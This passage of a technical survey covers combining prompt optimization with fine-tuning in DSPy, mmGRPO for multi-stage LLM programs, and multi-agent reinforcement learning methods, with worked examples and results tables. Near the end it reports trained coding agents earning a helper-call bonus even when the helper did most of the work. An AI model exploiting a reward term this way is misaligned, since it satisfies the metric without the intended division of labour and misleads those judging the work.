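Many of the winning margins are small compared with the variation between runs. The gain is fairly convincing for Mistral on HotpotQA, where P-W-P scored between 34.9% and 40.7% and prompt tuning alone between 32.7% and 34.7%. With Llama 3, the two ranges almost coincide, at 46.4–47.1% and 45.7–47.5%. On GSM8K, the winning sequence's range overlaps with that of prompt tuning alone for all three models. The Iris results are too noisy to rank the sequences, since Llama 3 with prompt tuning alone scored 62%, 96% and 80% in three runs.

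The paper reports relative gains of 5–78% on HotpotQA. P-W-P averaged 39.7% on this benchmark across the three models, and prompt tuning alone averaged 38.0%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

### Why the two steps might add up

Prompt tuning and fine-tuning learn from the same questions and the same kind of trace, so it is not obvious why using both should help. Soylu and colleagues expected prompt tuning to give fine-tuning more successful traces. If Mistral's training accuracy was similar to its test accuracy, it would have produced about 170 usable HotpotQA traces with its plain prompts and about 340 with tuned ones. Consistent with this explanation, P-W beat W in all eight columns where fine-tuning could start from the untuned program. But tuned prompts also change what the traces contain, and the experiment did not compare equal numbers of traces from each source.

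They also expected the last round of prompt tuning to adjust the program to its new weights. Adding that round to P-W raised all six HotpotQA and Iris scores, by between 1.3 and 38.6 points, and slightly lowered all three GSM8K scores. P-P is a more demanding comparison because it also has two rounds of prompt tuning, but no fine-tuning between them. Averaged over all nine scores, P-W-P was 0.2 points lower than P-P. On HotpotQA, it was ahead by 3.8 points with Mistral, 2.2 with Llama 2 and 0.2 with Llama 3. The evidence for fine-tuning in the middle therefore comes mostly from one program and two older models. Soylu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand why both steps matter.

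Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation in *WHALE*, where they measured which weaknesses each kind of update repaired. They alternated fine-tuning on correct rollouts with a search over the agent's harness, meaning its prompts and the code that handles tool results and controls when a run ends. On mathematics problems, 95.83% of the untrained model's responses hit the token limit. Harness search alone reached only 0.42% accuracy, because changes to the prompts and turn limits could not stop the model from writing too much. Fine-tuning cut the share of truncated responses to 30.83% and reached 15.42% accuracy, and alternating the two reached 24.79%.

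On the search-based question-answering task, by contrast, the methods complemented each other, because harness search mostly improved the searching and fine-tuning mostly improved the answering. Harness search raised the share of rollouts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, while fine-tuning improved retrieval only modestly. When such a document was present, however, the fine-tuned model answered correctly up to 79.93% of the time, compared with at most 57.28% with harness search alone. This also shows a risk of training on final answers, since the model became much better at answering without becoming much better at finding the evidence.

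### Results with newer models

Kim and colleagues also ran a version that alternated fine-tuning with changes to the prompts only, the closest recent test of BetterTogether's idea. They used Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Alternating beat either method alone on mathematics and chess puzzles but did worse than both on the search questions. Searching the whole harness instead of just the prompts added another 4.15 to 13.00 points, depending on the task. All these experiments used a single tool-using agent, so they do not test a division of labour between stages. Kim and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which somewhat inflates the reported accuracies.

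DSPy's documentation cites a case study by the software company Databricks on extracting information from long business documents with GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning alone added 1.9 points, GEPA alone added 2.1, and the two together added 4.8. The combined gain is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, but the documentation doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

Other work uses reinforcement learning as the fine-tuning step. Ziems and colleagues applied it after a round of prompt tuning. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternated reinforcement learning with GEPA and matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. Their models also stayed closer to the original weights at the same score, which fits their view that prompts can hold task-specific details that would otherwise have to go into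 the weights. The type of weight update matters too. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) added two reinforcement-style updates to agents already learning from their context. On a software-repair benchmark, both reduced the number of unfinished attempts, but only GRPO raised the success rate, while the other method produced more wrong submissions.

*Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) trains two generators, one for prompts and one for model weights, instead of alternating between prompt tuning and fine-tuning. The generators share some of their parameters.

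### The current version in DSPy

DSPy now lets a developer combine any of its optimizers in any order by naming each one and writing the sequence as a string. The default is `p -> w -> p`. The `p` can be GEPA or MIPROv2 instead of the original random search, and the sequence can leave out fine-tuning.

DSPy scores the original program and the result of every step on a validation set, then returns the program with the highest score, or the earlier one if two tie. Unless the developer supplies a validation set, DSPy holds out 10% of the training questions for this purpose. It therefore discards a harmful last step if that step lowers the validation score. Without any validation data, DSPy returns the latest program. If a step crashes, DSPy stops the sequence, returns the best program so far and records the error.

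When a model runs on the developer's own hardware, DSPy launches it before the first step, shuts it down to free memory for fine-tuning, and launches the new version afterwards. Models behind a commercial interface don't need to be launched, but their provider must offer fine-tuning. DSPy supports fine-tuning through OpenAI and Databricks as well as for local models.

By default, DSPy's fine-tuning step pools the data from all stages that use the same model, as in the 2024 experiment. Turning off the `multitask` setting gives each stage its own fine-tuning job and weights. Each stage then learns only from examples of its own task, such as query writing, but each job has less data.

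### A budget for three steps

Suppose the running example has 1,000 labelled questions and answers 40% of them correctly throughout. DSPy uses 900 for training and 100 for validation. With default settings, each prompt step tests 19 candidate programs, of which three are fixed baselines and 16 are random variants. Collecting demonstrations for them takes about 44 successful traces, which requires about 110 program runs at a 40% success rate.

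| Work | Program runs | Fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original program | 100 | 0 |
| First prompt step (110 + 19 × 100) | 2,010 | 0 |
| Collect traces and fine-tune | 900 | 1 |
| Second prompt step | 2,010 | 0 |
| Score the program after each of the three steps | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 5,320 | 1 |

Each run makes three model calls, for a total of about 16,000. The 360 successful traces yield 1,080 training examples, of which 720 are queries and 360 are answers. Training separate weights for the query writer and the answerer would require two fine-tuning jobs but no extra runs. For comparison, GEPA's budget on HotpotQA in the previous section was 6,871 rollouts. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily take more compute than the runs, since small adapters train quickly. Soylu and colleagues produced their whole table of results in about 75 GPU hours.

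### What goes wrong in practice

Fine-tuning needs successful traces, and a weak program may not produce any. Llama 2 scored 0% on Iris with its plain prompt. Guessing among the three species would score about 33%, so the model was probably not answering in the required form. Prompt tuning raised its score to 56.7%, which made fine-tuning possible. A stronger teacher can also supply the traces, as in bootstrapping, or the developer can sample each question several times. Kim and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question, which gives a program with a 10% chance of success a 57% chance of at least one usable trace. Relaxing the pass threshold produces more traces but worse ones. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a guide to these methods, warns that an inconsistent metric, such as a language model judge, will let some traces through by luck.

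Prompts tuned for the old weights can also work poorly with the new ones. With Llama 3 on HotpotQA, fine-tuning after prompt tuning lowered the score from 46.9% to 42.8%, and a second round of prompt tuning brought it back to 46.7%. DSPy keeps the old demonstrations in the prompts after fine-tuning unless the developer tells it not to, and a comment in its source code leaves open whether that is the right behaviour. The new weights are therefore worth scoring both with and without the demonstrations. A second round of fine-tuning can also lower the score, as it did for Llama 3 on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 44.1%.

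Shorter rounds reduce the mismatch. When Kim and colleagues ran all the fine-tuning before any harness search, accuracy on the search questions was 43.02%. Alternating every 0.6 passes through the training data gave 48.34%, and every 0.2 passes gave 50.09%. They got the best result, 52.82%, by ending each phase when its training score stopped improving.

Rounds can be too short as well. In one mathematics run with only two search iterations per round, the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance. The model then trained on rollouts from that harness, and the run became unstable.

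This kind of error is more likely when the optimizer reuses one small validation set. The budget above involves 42 scorings on the same 100 questions. At 40% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about five points. If 19 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about nine points above its true accuracy on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because the candidates answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared. Without a validation set, DSPy's random search scores candidates on the training questions, some of which may appear in the prompts as demonstrations. A larger validation set makes the choice more reliable, and DSPy allows a different set for each optimizer. The final program still needs a score on test questions that no step has used.

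## Reinforcement learning on a program with several stages

GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, but a program with several stages rarely produces such a set.

In four rollouts of the running example on the same question, the query writer's first call gets the same prompt every time. The prompt for its second call can differ because it includes whatever paragraph the first query found, and the answerer's prompt depends on all the searches. The number of calls can also vary. The code might skip the second search in some runs, or a stage might write something the code can't parse, which ends the rollout early.

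*Stronger-MAS* (2025), a paper on training teams of agents, argues that outputs can be compared fairly only if they respond to the same prompt. At every turn, its method samples several outputs from the same point in the run, so that they share a prompt, but this requires more sampling.

### Grouping calls by stage

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Module GRPO*, chose a simpler solution. Their method, mmGRPO, compares calls that occupy the same place in the program, even if their prompts differ:

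1. Run the program several times on the same input.
2. Score each final output. A rollout that broke off early gets a fallback score, such as a penalty for bad formatting.
3. Label every call with its stage and its position among that stage's calls in the rollout, for example "query writer, second call".
4. Put calls with the same label into one group, and give each call the final score of its rollout as its reward.
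5. Make the groups equal in size.
6. Compute the advantages within each group, and update the weights of the stage that produced it.

Step 5 has two settings. "Truncate" discards any group that lacks a call from one of the rollouts. "Fill" keeps the group and, when a rollout has too few calls to a stage, duplicates that rollout's existing calls to the stage. Ziems and colleagues used "fill" in their experiments. The algorithm then removes or duplicates entries to reach the target group size, giving priority to selections whose rewards vary more.

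### The loss

For a group of G calls to stage M, training maximizes the following objective (the loss is its negative):

J(θ_M) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min(ωᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ωᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ) − β D_KL } ]

where

ωᵢₜ = p_new(oᵢₜ | qᵢ, oᵢ,₍<ₜ₎) / p_old(oᵢₜ | qᵢ, oᵢ,₍<ₜ₎)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_M | The weights of stage M |
| E | The average over many groups |
| qᵢ, oᵢ, rᵢ | The prompt and output of the group's i-th call, and the final reward of its rollout |
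| \|oᵢ\| | The number of tokens in the output |
| oᵢₜ, oᵢ,₍<ₜ₎ | The output's t-th token, and all the tokens before it |
| p_new, p_old | The token's probability under the weights in training, and under the weights that generated the rollouts |
| ωᵢₜ | The ratio of those two probabilities |
| Âᵢ | The advantage, from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards |
| ε | The width of the band on either side of 1 within which "clip" holds the ratio |
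| D_KL, β | The KL divergence from the reference model, and the weight of that penalty |

Ordinary GRPO uses a single prompt q for the whole group, whereas mmGRPO uses qᵢ because each call may have its own prompt. The objective also allows each stage to have its own weights, although the stages shared one set in all the experiments. For a program with a single call, mmGRPO is the same as GRPO.

### Four rollouts worked by hand

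Suppose the designer of the running example lets the query writer mark its first query as sufficient, in which case the code skips the second search. Four rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | First query | Second query | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release" | "Andrew Wood earlier band" | "Malfunkshun" | 1 |
| B | "Mother Love Bone member died before Apple release" | "Andrew Wood first band" | "Pearl Jam" | 0 |
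| C | "Apple release date" | None | "Malfunkshun" | 1 |
| D | "Mother Love Bone singer earlier band" | None | "Malfunkshun" | 1 |

In B, both searches found the right paragraphs, but the answerer picked the wrong name from them. In C, the search returned an article about a computer company, and the answerer recalled the answer from its original training. In D, one query found the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, which was enough to answer the question.

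Before any padding, these rollouts form three groups:

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer, first call | A 1, B 0, C 1, D 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | A +0.58, B −1.73, C +0.58, D +0.58 |
| Query writer, second call | A 1, B 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A +1, B −1 |
| Answerer | A 1, B 0, C 1, D 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | A +0.58, B −1.73, C +0.58, D +0.58 |

"Truncate" would discard the group of second calls, so the model would learn nothing from A's and B's second queries. "Fill" adds a copy of C's only query and a copy of D's to the group, so C's useless query counts twice. The group's rewards become 1, 0, 1, 1, which changes the advantage of A's second query from +1 to +0.58 and that of B's from −1 to −1.73.

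Once the groups are filled, each contains one call from every rollout and therefore the same four rewards. Every call in a rollout then has the same advantage, as it would if the algorithm compared whole rollouts, unless the last adjustment of group sizes selects different rollouts for different groups.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) describes two other ways to handle unequal counts. M-GRPO duplicates or drops subordinate agents' runs to reach a fixed number, and Dr. MAS normalizes advantages separately for each agent. Putting all six of the query writer's calls above into a single group would give each query from a correct rollout an advantage of +0.71 and each of B's two queries −1.41.

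### Grouping whole rollouts

Ziems and colleagues later added a version that keeps each rollout intact. It computes one advantage per rollout and applies it to every token that any stage generated. Without the clipping and the KL penalty, the objective is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σⱼ Σₜ ωᵢⱼₜ Âᵢ ]

Here j runs over the calls in rollout i, t over the tokens in each call, and Lᵢ is the total number of tokens the model generated in that rollout. Rollouts with different numbers of calls can belong to the same group, so no padding is necessary.

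The two versions also weight long and short outputs differently. Suppose rollout A has two queries of 20 tokens each, and the answerer writes 160 tokens, including its reasoning. When the algorithm groups calls by stage, it averages over the tokens in each call, so the three calls count equally and the two queries get two-thirds of the weight. When it groups whole rollouts, each of the 200 tokens counts equally, so the queries get one-fifth.

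Grouping by stage has a practical advantage because existing GRPO software already takes separate prompts and outputs. Ziems and colleagues also thought it might suit programs whose stages produce outputs of very different lengths.

### The privacy-preserving delegation task

One of their test programs, from *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), gets help from a powerful commercial model without revealing the user's personal details. A weaker model on hardware the user trusts performs two stages. The first stage rewrites the user's query as a request without the private details. After the commercial model replies, the second stage uses the reply and the original query to write the final response.

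For example, one user wants a friendly opening for an email that thanks Sara for a call about the FRC's IPAEP. The private items are "Sara", "FRC" and "IPAEP". A safe request might be for a thank-you email to someone who has agreed to provide disability accommodations.

The example comes from PUPA, a dataset of 901 real queries to ChatGPT and GPT-4, with about three private items per query. A judging model compares the program's response with the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 response, in both orders to counter any preference for position. Quality is 1 if the program's response is at least as good, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Leakage is the share of private items that appear in the request. DSPy's *Tutorial* on training this program combines them as

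score = (quality + 1 − leakage) / 2

A good response to the Sara query scores 0.83 if the request leaks one of the three names. A program scores 0.5 if it writes a good response but sends every private item to the commercial model, or if it leaks nothing but writes a bad response. It can score 1 without delegating, by sending an empty request and answering well on its own.

The quality verdict is a noisy reward. Human raters agreed with 65.4% of the judge's passing verdicts and 70.8% of its failing ones.

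Li and colleagues used prompts from MIPROv2, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the commercial one. Their pipeline preserved quality on 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private items. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) still treats it as a strong baseline, but notes that a local model could also choose whether to send each query to the commercial model.

### The experiments

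Ziems and colleagues tested mmGRPO on three tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One task, Banking77, uses a single call to sort a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories. With only one call, mmGRPO is the same as ordinary GRPO, so this task served as a check on the implementation. The delegation program calls each of its two stages once and uses GPT-4.1 mini as the commercial model.

The HoVer program searches for the articles needed to check a claim. It runs four searches, alternating between writing queries and taking notes. The first search uses the claim itself, and the program takes no notes after the last one, so a complete rollout calls each stage three times and produces six groups. The metric is the share of relevant articles among the 100 passages it returns. All three programs fix the number of calls in advance, so a rollout could make fewer calls only if it failed.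 The experiments therefore provide little evidence about programs that choose how often to call a stage.

Each mmGRPO run took 750 steps with four inputs per step and 12 rollouts per input, or 36,000 rollouts. For the combined method, Ziems and colleagues first tuned the prompts with MIPROv2, then trained the weights with those prompts fixed. This sequence is the first half of the alternating procedure in BetterTogether. The table gives the average score over three runs and the variation between them.

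| Task and model | Untuned | MIPROv2 | mmGRPO | MIPROv2, then mmGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama | 58.4 ± 1.4 | 59.4 ± 0.4 | 63.7 ± 3.2 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |
| Banking77, Qwen | 64.6 ± 1.2 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 1.8 |
| Delegation, Llama | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 83.9 ± 5.6 | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 86.5 ± 5.0 |
| Delegation, Qwen | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 4.3 | 83.3 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 4.1 |
| HoVer, Llama | 59.5 ± 2.2 | 63.4 ± 3.0 | 60.2 ± 1.2 | 68.3 ± 2.7 |
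| HoVer, Qwen | 60.6 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 1.0 | 71.5 ± 1.5 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The first version's abstract claims average gains of 11% over the untuned model and 5% over prompt tuning alone, and Ziems and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 conference repeats both figures. They match the latest results as relative gains. In percentage points, the combined method gained 7.1 over the untuned model and 3.4 over prompt tuning alone. On the two programs with several stages, the averages were 68.7 for the untuned program, 73.7 for MIPROv2, 74.6 for mmGRPO and 76.9 for the combination.

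Combining prompt tuning with mmGRPO beat prompt tuning alone in all six rows, but mmGRPO alone in only four. The combination tied with mmGRPO on Banking77 with Llama and was 2.2 points behind on delegation with Qwen. Several differences are within the variation between runs, especially on delegation.

HoVer with Llama provides the best evidence for tuning the prompts first. Training the weights with the plain prompts gained only 0.7 points, whereas training them after prompt tuning added 4.9. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak program finds too few good rollouts to learn from. For a metric that is either 0 or 1, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability that all G rollouts get the same reward, and so teach the model nothing, as

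p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the program's success rate on that input. With 12 rollouts, this is 54% if the program succeeds 5% of the time, but only 0.2% if it succeeds 40% of the time. HoVer's metric gives partial credit, so identical rewards should be less common there.

Whole-rollout grouping scored 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen, compared with 71.0 for grouping by stage. But this experiment also used a different loss, CISPO, and additional tuning of the group and batch sizes, so the 4.3-point difference can't be credited to the grouping alone.

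### What changed in the stages

Ziems and colleagues also read HoVer rollouts in which mmGRPO had done better than both the untuned program and MIPROv2. In one, the untuned query writer produced a full question about a web series with Jessica Stroup and Alex Wise, which retrieved none of the three relevant articles. MIPROv2's query, "Alex Wise Iron Fist character", retrieved two. After mmGRPO, the query was a longer string of names and retrieved all three.

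The note-taking stage changed too. One claim was that Manning Field is named after the American football player Eli Manning. The other two programs recorded this as a fact before any passage had confirmed it, while the note-taker trained with mmGRPO wrote that the search results didn't mention it. The query writer can use such a note to search for the missing information.

In these examples, training on the final score made both stages better at their assigned jobs, but the examples are only a few selected successes. One of the improved queries contained the name Huell Howser, which was not in the claim. The name may have come from the notes or from the query writer's original training.

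### Cost

An average mmGRPO run took 18.7 hours on two H100 graphics processors, or 37.4 GPU hours. MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one. Reinforcement learning used about 27 times as much GPU time and gained 4.9 points, while prompt tuning gained 3.7. On the delegation task, 36,000 rollouts can also require up to 36,000 paid calls to the commercial model, plus the judge's calls.

DSPy includes the method but labels it extremely experimental. In its delegation tutorial, three hours of training on four H100s raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 54.6% to 60.0%. In its multi-hop research tutorial, about 18 hours of training raised recall from 61.8% to 66.2%. Both tutorials warn that prompt optimizers usually offer better value.

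### The same reward for every call

mmGRPO gives every call in a rollout the same final reward, regardless of what the call contributed. In the worked example, B's two good queries each got an advantage of −1.73 after filling, because the answerer made a mistake. C's useless query got +0.58.

This does not necessarily push training in the wrong direction. If good queries lead to correct answers more often than bad ones, they will have a higher advantage on average, and the effects of the other stages will tend to cancel out over many rollouts. Different prompts within a group make the group's mean a less precise baseline, but they mostly add noise, because the rewards of the other rollouts don't depend on the output in question. Copies from padding are more of a concern, because they give some calls extra weight.

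The shared reward does little harm when the other stages are reliable, since the result then depends mainly on the stage that varies. The reward is noisier for a stage that has only a modest effect on the result. Suppose a good query leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. In about a third of groups with six rollouts of each kind, the bad queries will succeed at least as often as the good ones. A program with more stages has more sources of this noise.

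Sometimes a stage can't affect part of the reward. In the delegation program, the second stage writes its response after the request has gone out, so it can't affect the leakage. Two identical responses can still have rewards of 1 and 0.83 because one request leaked a name, and this difference is noise for the second stage.

More rollouts can average out such noise, but they can't supply a missing training signal. If the answerer always answers "Malfunkshun" from memory, the reward is the same whatever the query writer searches for, so training on it won't improve the queries.

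## Training a team of agents on one shared reward

In the programs that Ziems and colleagues trained, the code fixed the order of the stages. Agents in a team can instead exchange messages over several turns, so each agent's prompt includes what its teammates have written. For example, a tester may write tests for a coder's function, and the two revise their work until the function passes. The training signal can still be a single score for the team's result, such as the share of the benchmark's own tests that the final function passes. This signal has several names, including team reward, joint reward and, in *Avalon-M1* (2026), collective reward.

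### One reward, several learners

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a team with a standard model of cooperation, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent sees only its own history of prompts and outputs, and chooses its next output from that history. The outputs of all n agents at turn t together earn one reward. Training looks for the policies that maximize the expected total over all turns:

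E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, …, aₙₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the task and aᵢₜ is the output of agent i.

A designer could give each agent its own reward, but the agents' interests might then conflict. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose between actions X and Y. The team earns 10 points if both choose X, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer divides the points as follows, with agent 1's share first:

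| | Agent 2 chooses X | Agent 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses X | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses Y | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both agents choose X, either can gain a point by switching to Y, but this lowers the team's total by three points. Once one has switched, neither gains by changing its action, so the total stays at 7. If both agents receive the team's total as their reward, neither can raise its own reward by lowering that total.

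Learning from a shared reward is still hard, because the value of an agent's output depends on what its teammates do with it, and they are learning too. Suppose the coder learns to leave out input checks because the tester always catches the resulting errors. If an update then makes the tester worse at catching them, leaving out the checks starts to lower the score, although the coder hasn't changed.

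### Training together or separately

A developer can train one agent while keeping its partner fixed, so that the agent doesn't have to adjust to a partner that keeps changing. However, the agent then adapts to the partner's current weaknesses.

Suppose one agent writes a helper function and another writes the main function that calls it. The program passes its tests 90% of the time if both agents represent the data as lists, 60% if both use strings, and never if they differ. The untrained helper writer uses strings 80% of the time. If the developer keeps the helper writer fixed and trains only the main writer, the main writer succeeds 48% of the time with strings and 18% with lists, so it learns to use strings. If the developer then trains the helper writer with the new main writer, it will learn to use strings as well, and the team will stop improving at 60%. Joint training can reach 90%,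 though it may also settle on strings.

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) also argue for joint training, using a method called MAPoRL. Several models answer a question independently and then discuss their answers. A verifier model scores the answers, and a multi-agent version of PPO trains all the participants together. Their rewards are aligned but not identical, so the method is close to training on one shared reward. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, *Stronger-MAS* reports 81.0% accuracy for Phi-3-mini trained with MAPoRL, up from 65.0% for the plain model. But an untrained team with a reasoning agent and a tool-using agent reached 84.4% with the same model, and training raised this to 88.7%. Access to a suitable tool therefore improved accuracy at least as much as learning to debate.

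The most striking evidence for joint training comes from Plan-Path, a task in *Stronger-MAS* where agents find a route across a 10 × 10 grid. A tool-using agent writes code to search for a route, and a planning agent checks the result and gives the final list of moves. The experiment used Qwen3 1.7B.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, one agent | 5.0 |
| Tool agent trained and tested alone | 11.0 |
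| Planning agent trained and tested alone | 14.5 |
| Both trained alone, then combined | 16.0 |
| Both trained together | 96.0 |
| Both trained together, then given each other's weights | 6.0 |

Training the agents alone improved their individual skills but gave them no practice using each other's output. The large gain from joint training suggests that they mostly needed to learn to work together. This comparison differs from the one with lists and strings because the separately trained agents had no partner, not even a fixed one.

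When the two agents' weights were swapped, accuracy dropped almost to the level of the untrained single agent. The two sets of weights had clearly learned different jobs. The drop is weaker evidence that each agent was doing the job in its role prompt, since two agents could divide the work differently and still fail when swapped. A mismatch in output format could also account for part of the drop.

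### One advantage for the whole team

Liu and colleagues adapted GRPO to teams in a method called MAGRPO. For each task, every agent generates G outputs. The algorithm combines output g from each agent into one joint attempt, scores it, and gives every agent in that attempt the same advantage:

Â₍g,t₎ = R₍g,t₎ − (1/G) Σⱼ R₍j,t₎

R₍g,t₎ is the sum of the rewards that attempt g earns from turn t onwards. Suppose an attempt scores 0.2 at first and 0.8 after a revision. Its outputs in turn 1 then have a return of 1.0, and those in turn 2 have a return of 0.8, because they can't affect a reward that the team has already received. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each agent has its own weights θᵢ, which the algorithm updates to increase

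J(θᵢ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_g Â₍g,t₎ log π_θᵢ(output | history) ]

Liu and colleagues use neither clipping nor a KL penalty. Clipping is unnecessary because they generate new outputs for every update, and they left out the KL penalty so that the models would be free to move away from their original behaviour.

The writing experiments used two Qwen3 1.7B agents. In one task, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post while the other wrote a detailed one. In the other, the agents wrote two parts of a scientific paper's introduction, working from its abstract. The trained teams earned 94.5% and 93.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% and 44.9% for one Qwen3 4B model. They also took about a third of the time, because the agents wrote in parallel.

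The writing reward was a weak measure of quality, though. It checked the lengths of the two texts, how many words they had in common, and whether they used transition words such as "therefore", but not whether a summary was accurate. The 4B model also had no training on this reward. These results show that two agents can learn to coordinate length and style without seeing each other's text, but they are weak evidence that the writing improved.

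The coding experiments had a better measure, the share of unit tests passed. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, and CoopHumanEval, the researchers' own collection of problems that divide naturally into two functions. One Qwen2.5-Coder 3B agent wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without communicating within a turn. In the two-turn version, the agents could revise their code after receiving error reports. The baseline was a single 7B model from the same family.

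| Method | HumanEval: tests passed (%) | CoopHumanEval: tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, fine-tuned with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained 3B models | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, two turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training made the team much better, but the single-turn team beat the fine-tuned 7B model only on problems chosen to suit two agents. The two-turn team did better on both problem sets, with the help of the error reports.

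Liu and colleagues also found that the main agent sometimes broke up the problem and left part of it to the helper. In other cases, the helper function contained the core logic, and the main function only added a backup or made small changes to the result. With few training problems suited to cooperation, the main agent usually took this smaller role. The reward included a bonus for calling and using the helper function, so the agents could earn that bonus even when the helper solved most of the problem.

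### Comparing outputs from the same point in a run

MAGRPO compares joint attempts at every turn, even when their histories have diverged. *Stronger-MAS* argues that this makes training unstable. Its method, AT-GRPO (Agent- and Turn-wise GRPO), instead compares K outputs sampled from the same prompt and continues the run from the one with the highest reward. The experiments used two agents, four turns and K = 4, so a full run takes 32 model calls.

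Agent i's reward at turn t combines a team reward and a local one:

r₍t,i₎ = α · r_team + r_local,i

The experiments set α to 1. When a coder and a tester work together, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own code's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. The experiments therefore test a combination of shared and local rewards. AT-GRPO also needs a score at every turn, which many tasks can't provide. Because each run continues from the best of four outputs, agents see better work from their teammates during training than they will afterward.

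The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on three kinds of task. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are programming benchmarks, and OlympiadBench contains competition math problems. "Team, GRPO" compares whole rollouts even if their histories differ.

| Method | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 54.8 |
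| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 56.5 |
| Team, GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 56.8 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 56.6 |

Ordinary GRPO left the team worse than before training on all three programming and mathematics benchmarks. AT-GRPO avoided this decline, but it improved on the untrained team by only 0.5 points on CodeContests and at most 0.3 on OlympiadBench. Its large improvements were on the puzzles, where it did far better than GRPO on Sokoban but no better on Plan-Path. With the 1.7B model, however, it also beat GRPO on Plan-Path, by 96% to 82% when the agents shared weights.

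The choice of groups may matter more in larger teams. *Stronger-MAS* tested teams of reasoners and tool users, with a judge to combine their answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary GRPO levelled off at 34.1% with seven agents, while AT-GRPO reached 47.7%.

### Shared or separate weights

As in fine-tuning, a shared policy lets each role learn from the others' data, while separate policies stop an update for one role from changing another. In *Stronger-MAS*, separate policies helped most with programming, presumably because writing code and writing tests are different skills. With the 1.7B model, they scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the shared policy on three programming benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the shared policy scored 39.6% and separate policies scored 35.2%. The tool user and the reasoner both have to reason about the problem, so each can probably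 learn from the other's examples. The shared policy's advantage almost disappeared with the 8B model. On the puzzles, the choice made little difference once both arrangements scored close to 100%.

Separate policies also need more hardware. The training system in *Stronger-MAS* gives every policy its own group of processors to generate outputs and update weights. LoRA adapters on a common base model would save much of the memory. These differences are small enough that a developer should test both arrangements, as *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* does under more controlled conditions.

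### Agents with different average rewards

Even when all agents share the team's reward, its average can differ between them, because they may not all take part in every rollout. *Dr. MAS* (2026) identifies this as a source of unstable gradients. Ordinary GRPO uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards of all rollouts in the group. The proposed alternative computes them separately for each agent k, using only the rollouts in which that agent acted. In a rollout i with reward Rᵢ, the agent's advantage is then

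Aᵢ,ₖ = (Rᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

Suppose a leader can answer a question alone or call a helper. In eight rollouts, the leader works alone four times and succeeds each time. It calls the helper in the other four and succeeds once.

| Basis for comparison | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rollouts | 0.625 | 0.48 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
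| The helper's four rollouts | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With the team's mean, the helper's outputs have advantages of +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 and −1.29, which average −0.77. Training then makes most of what the helper writes less likely, including useful steps, because the leader tends to do better alone. With the helper's own mean, the advantages average zero, and the successful output's advantage is well above the others.

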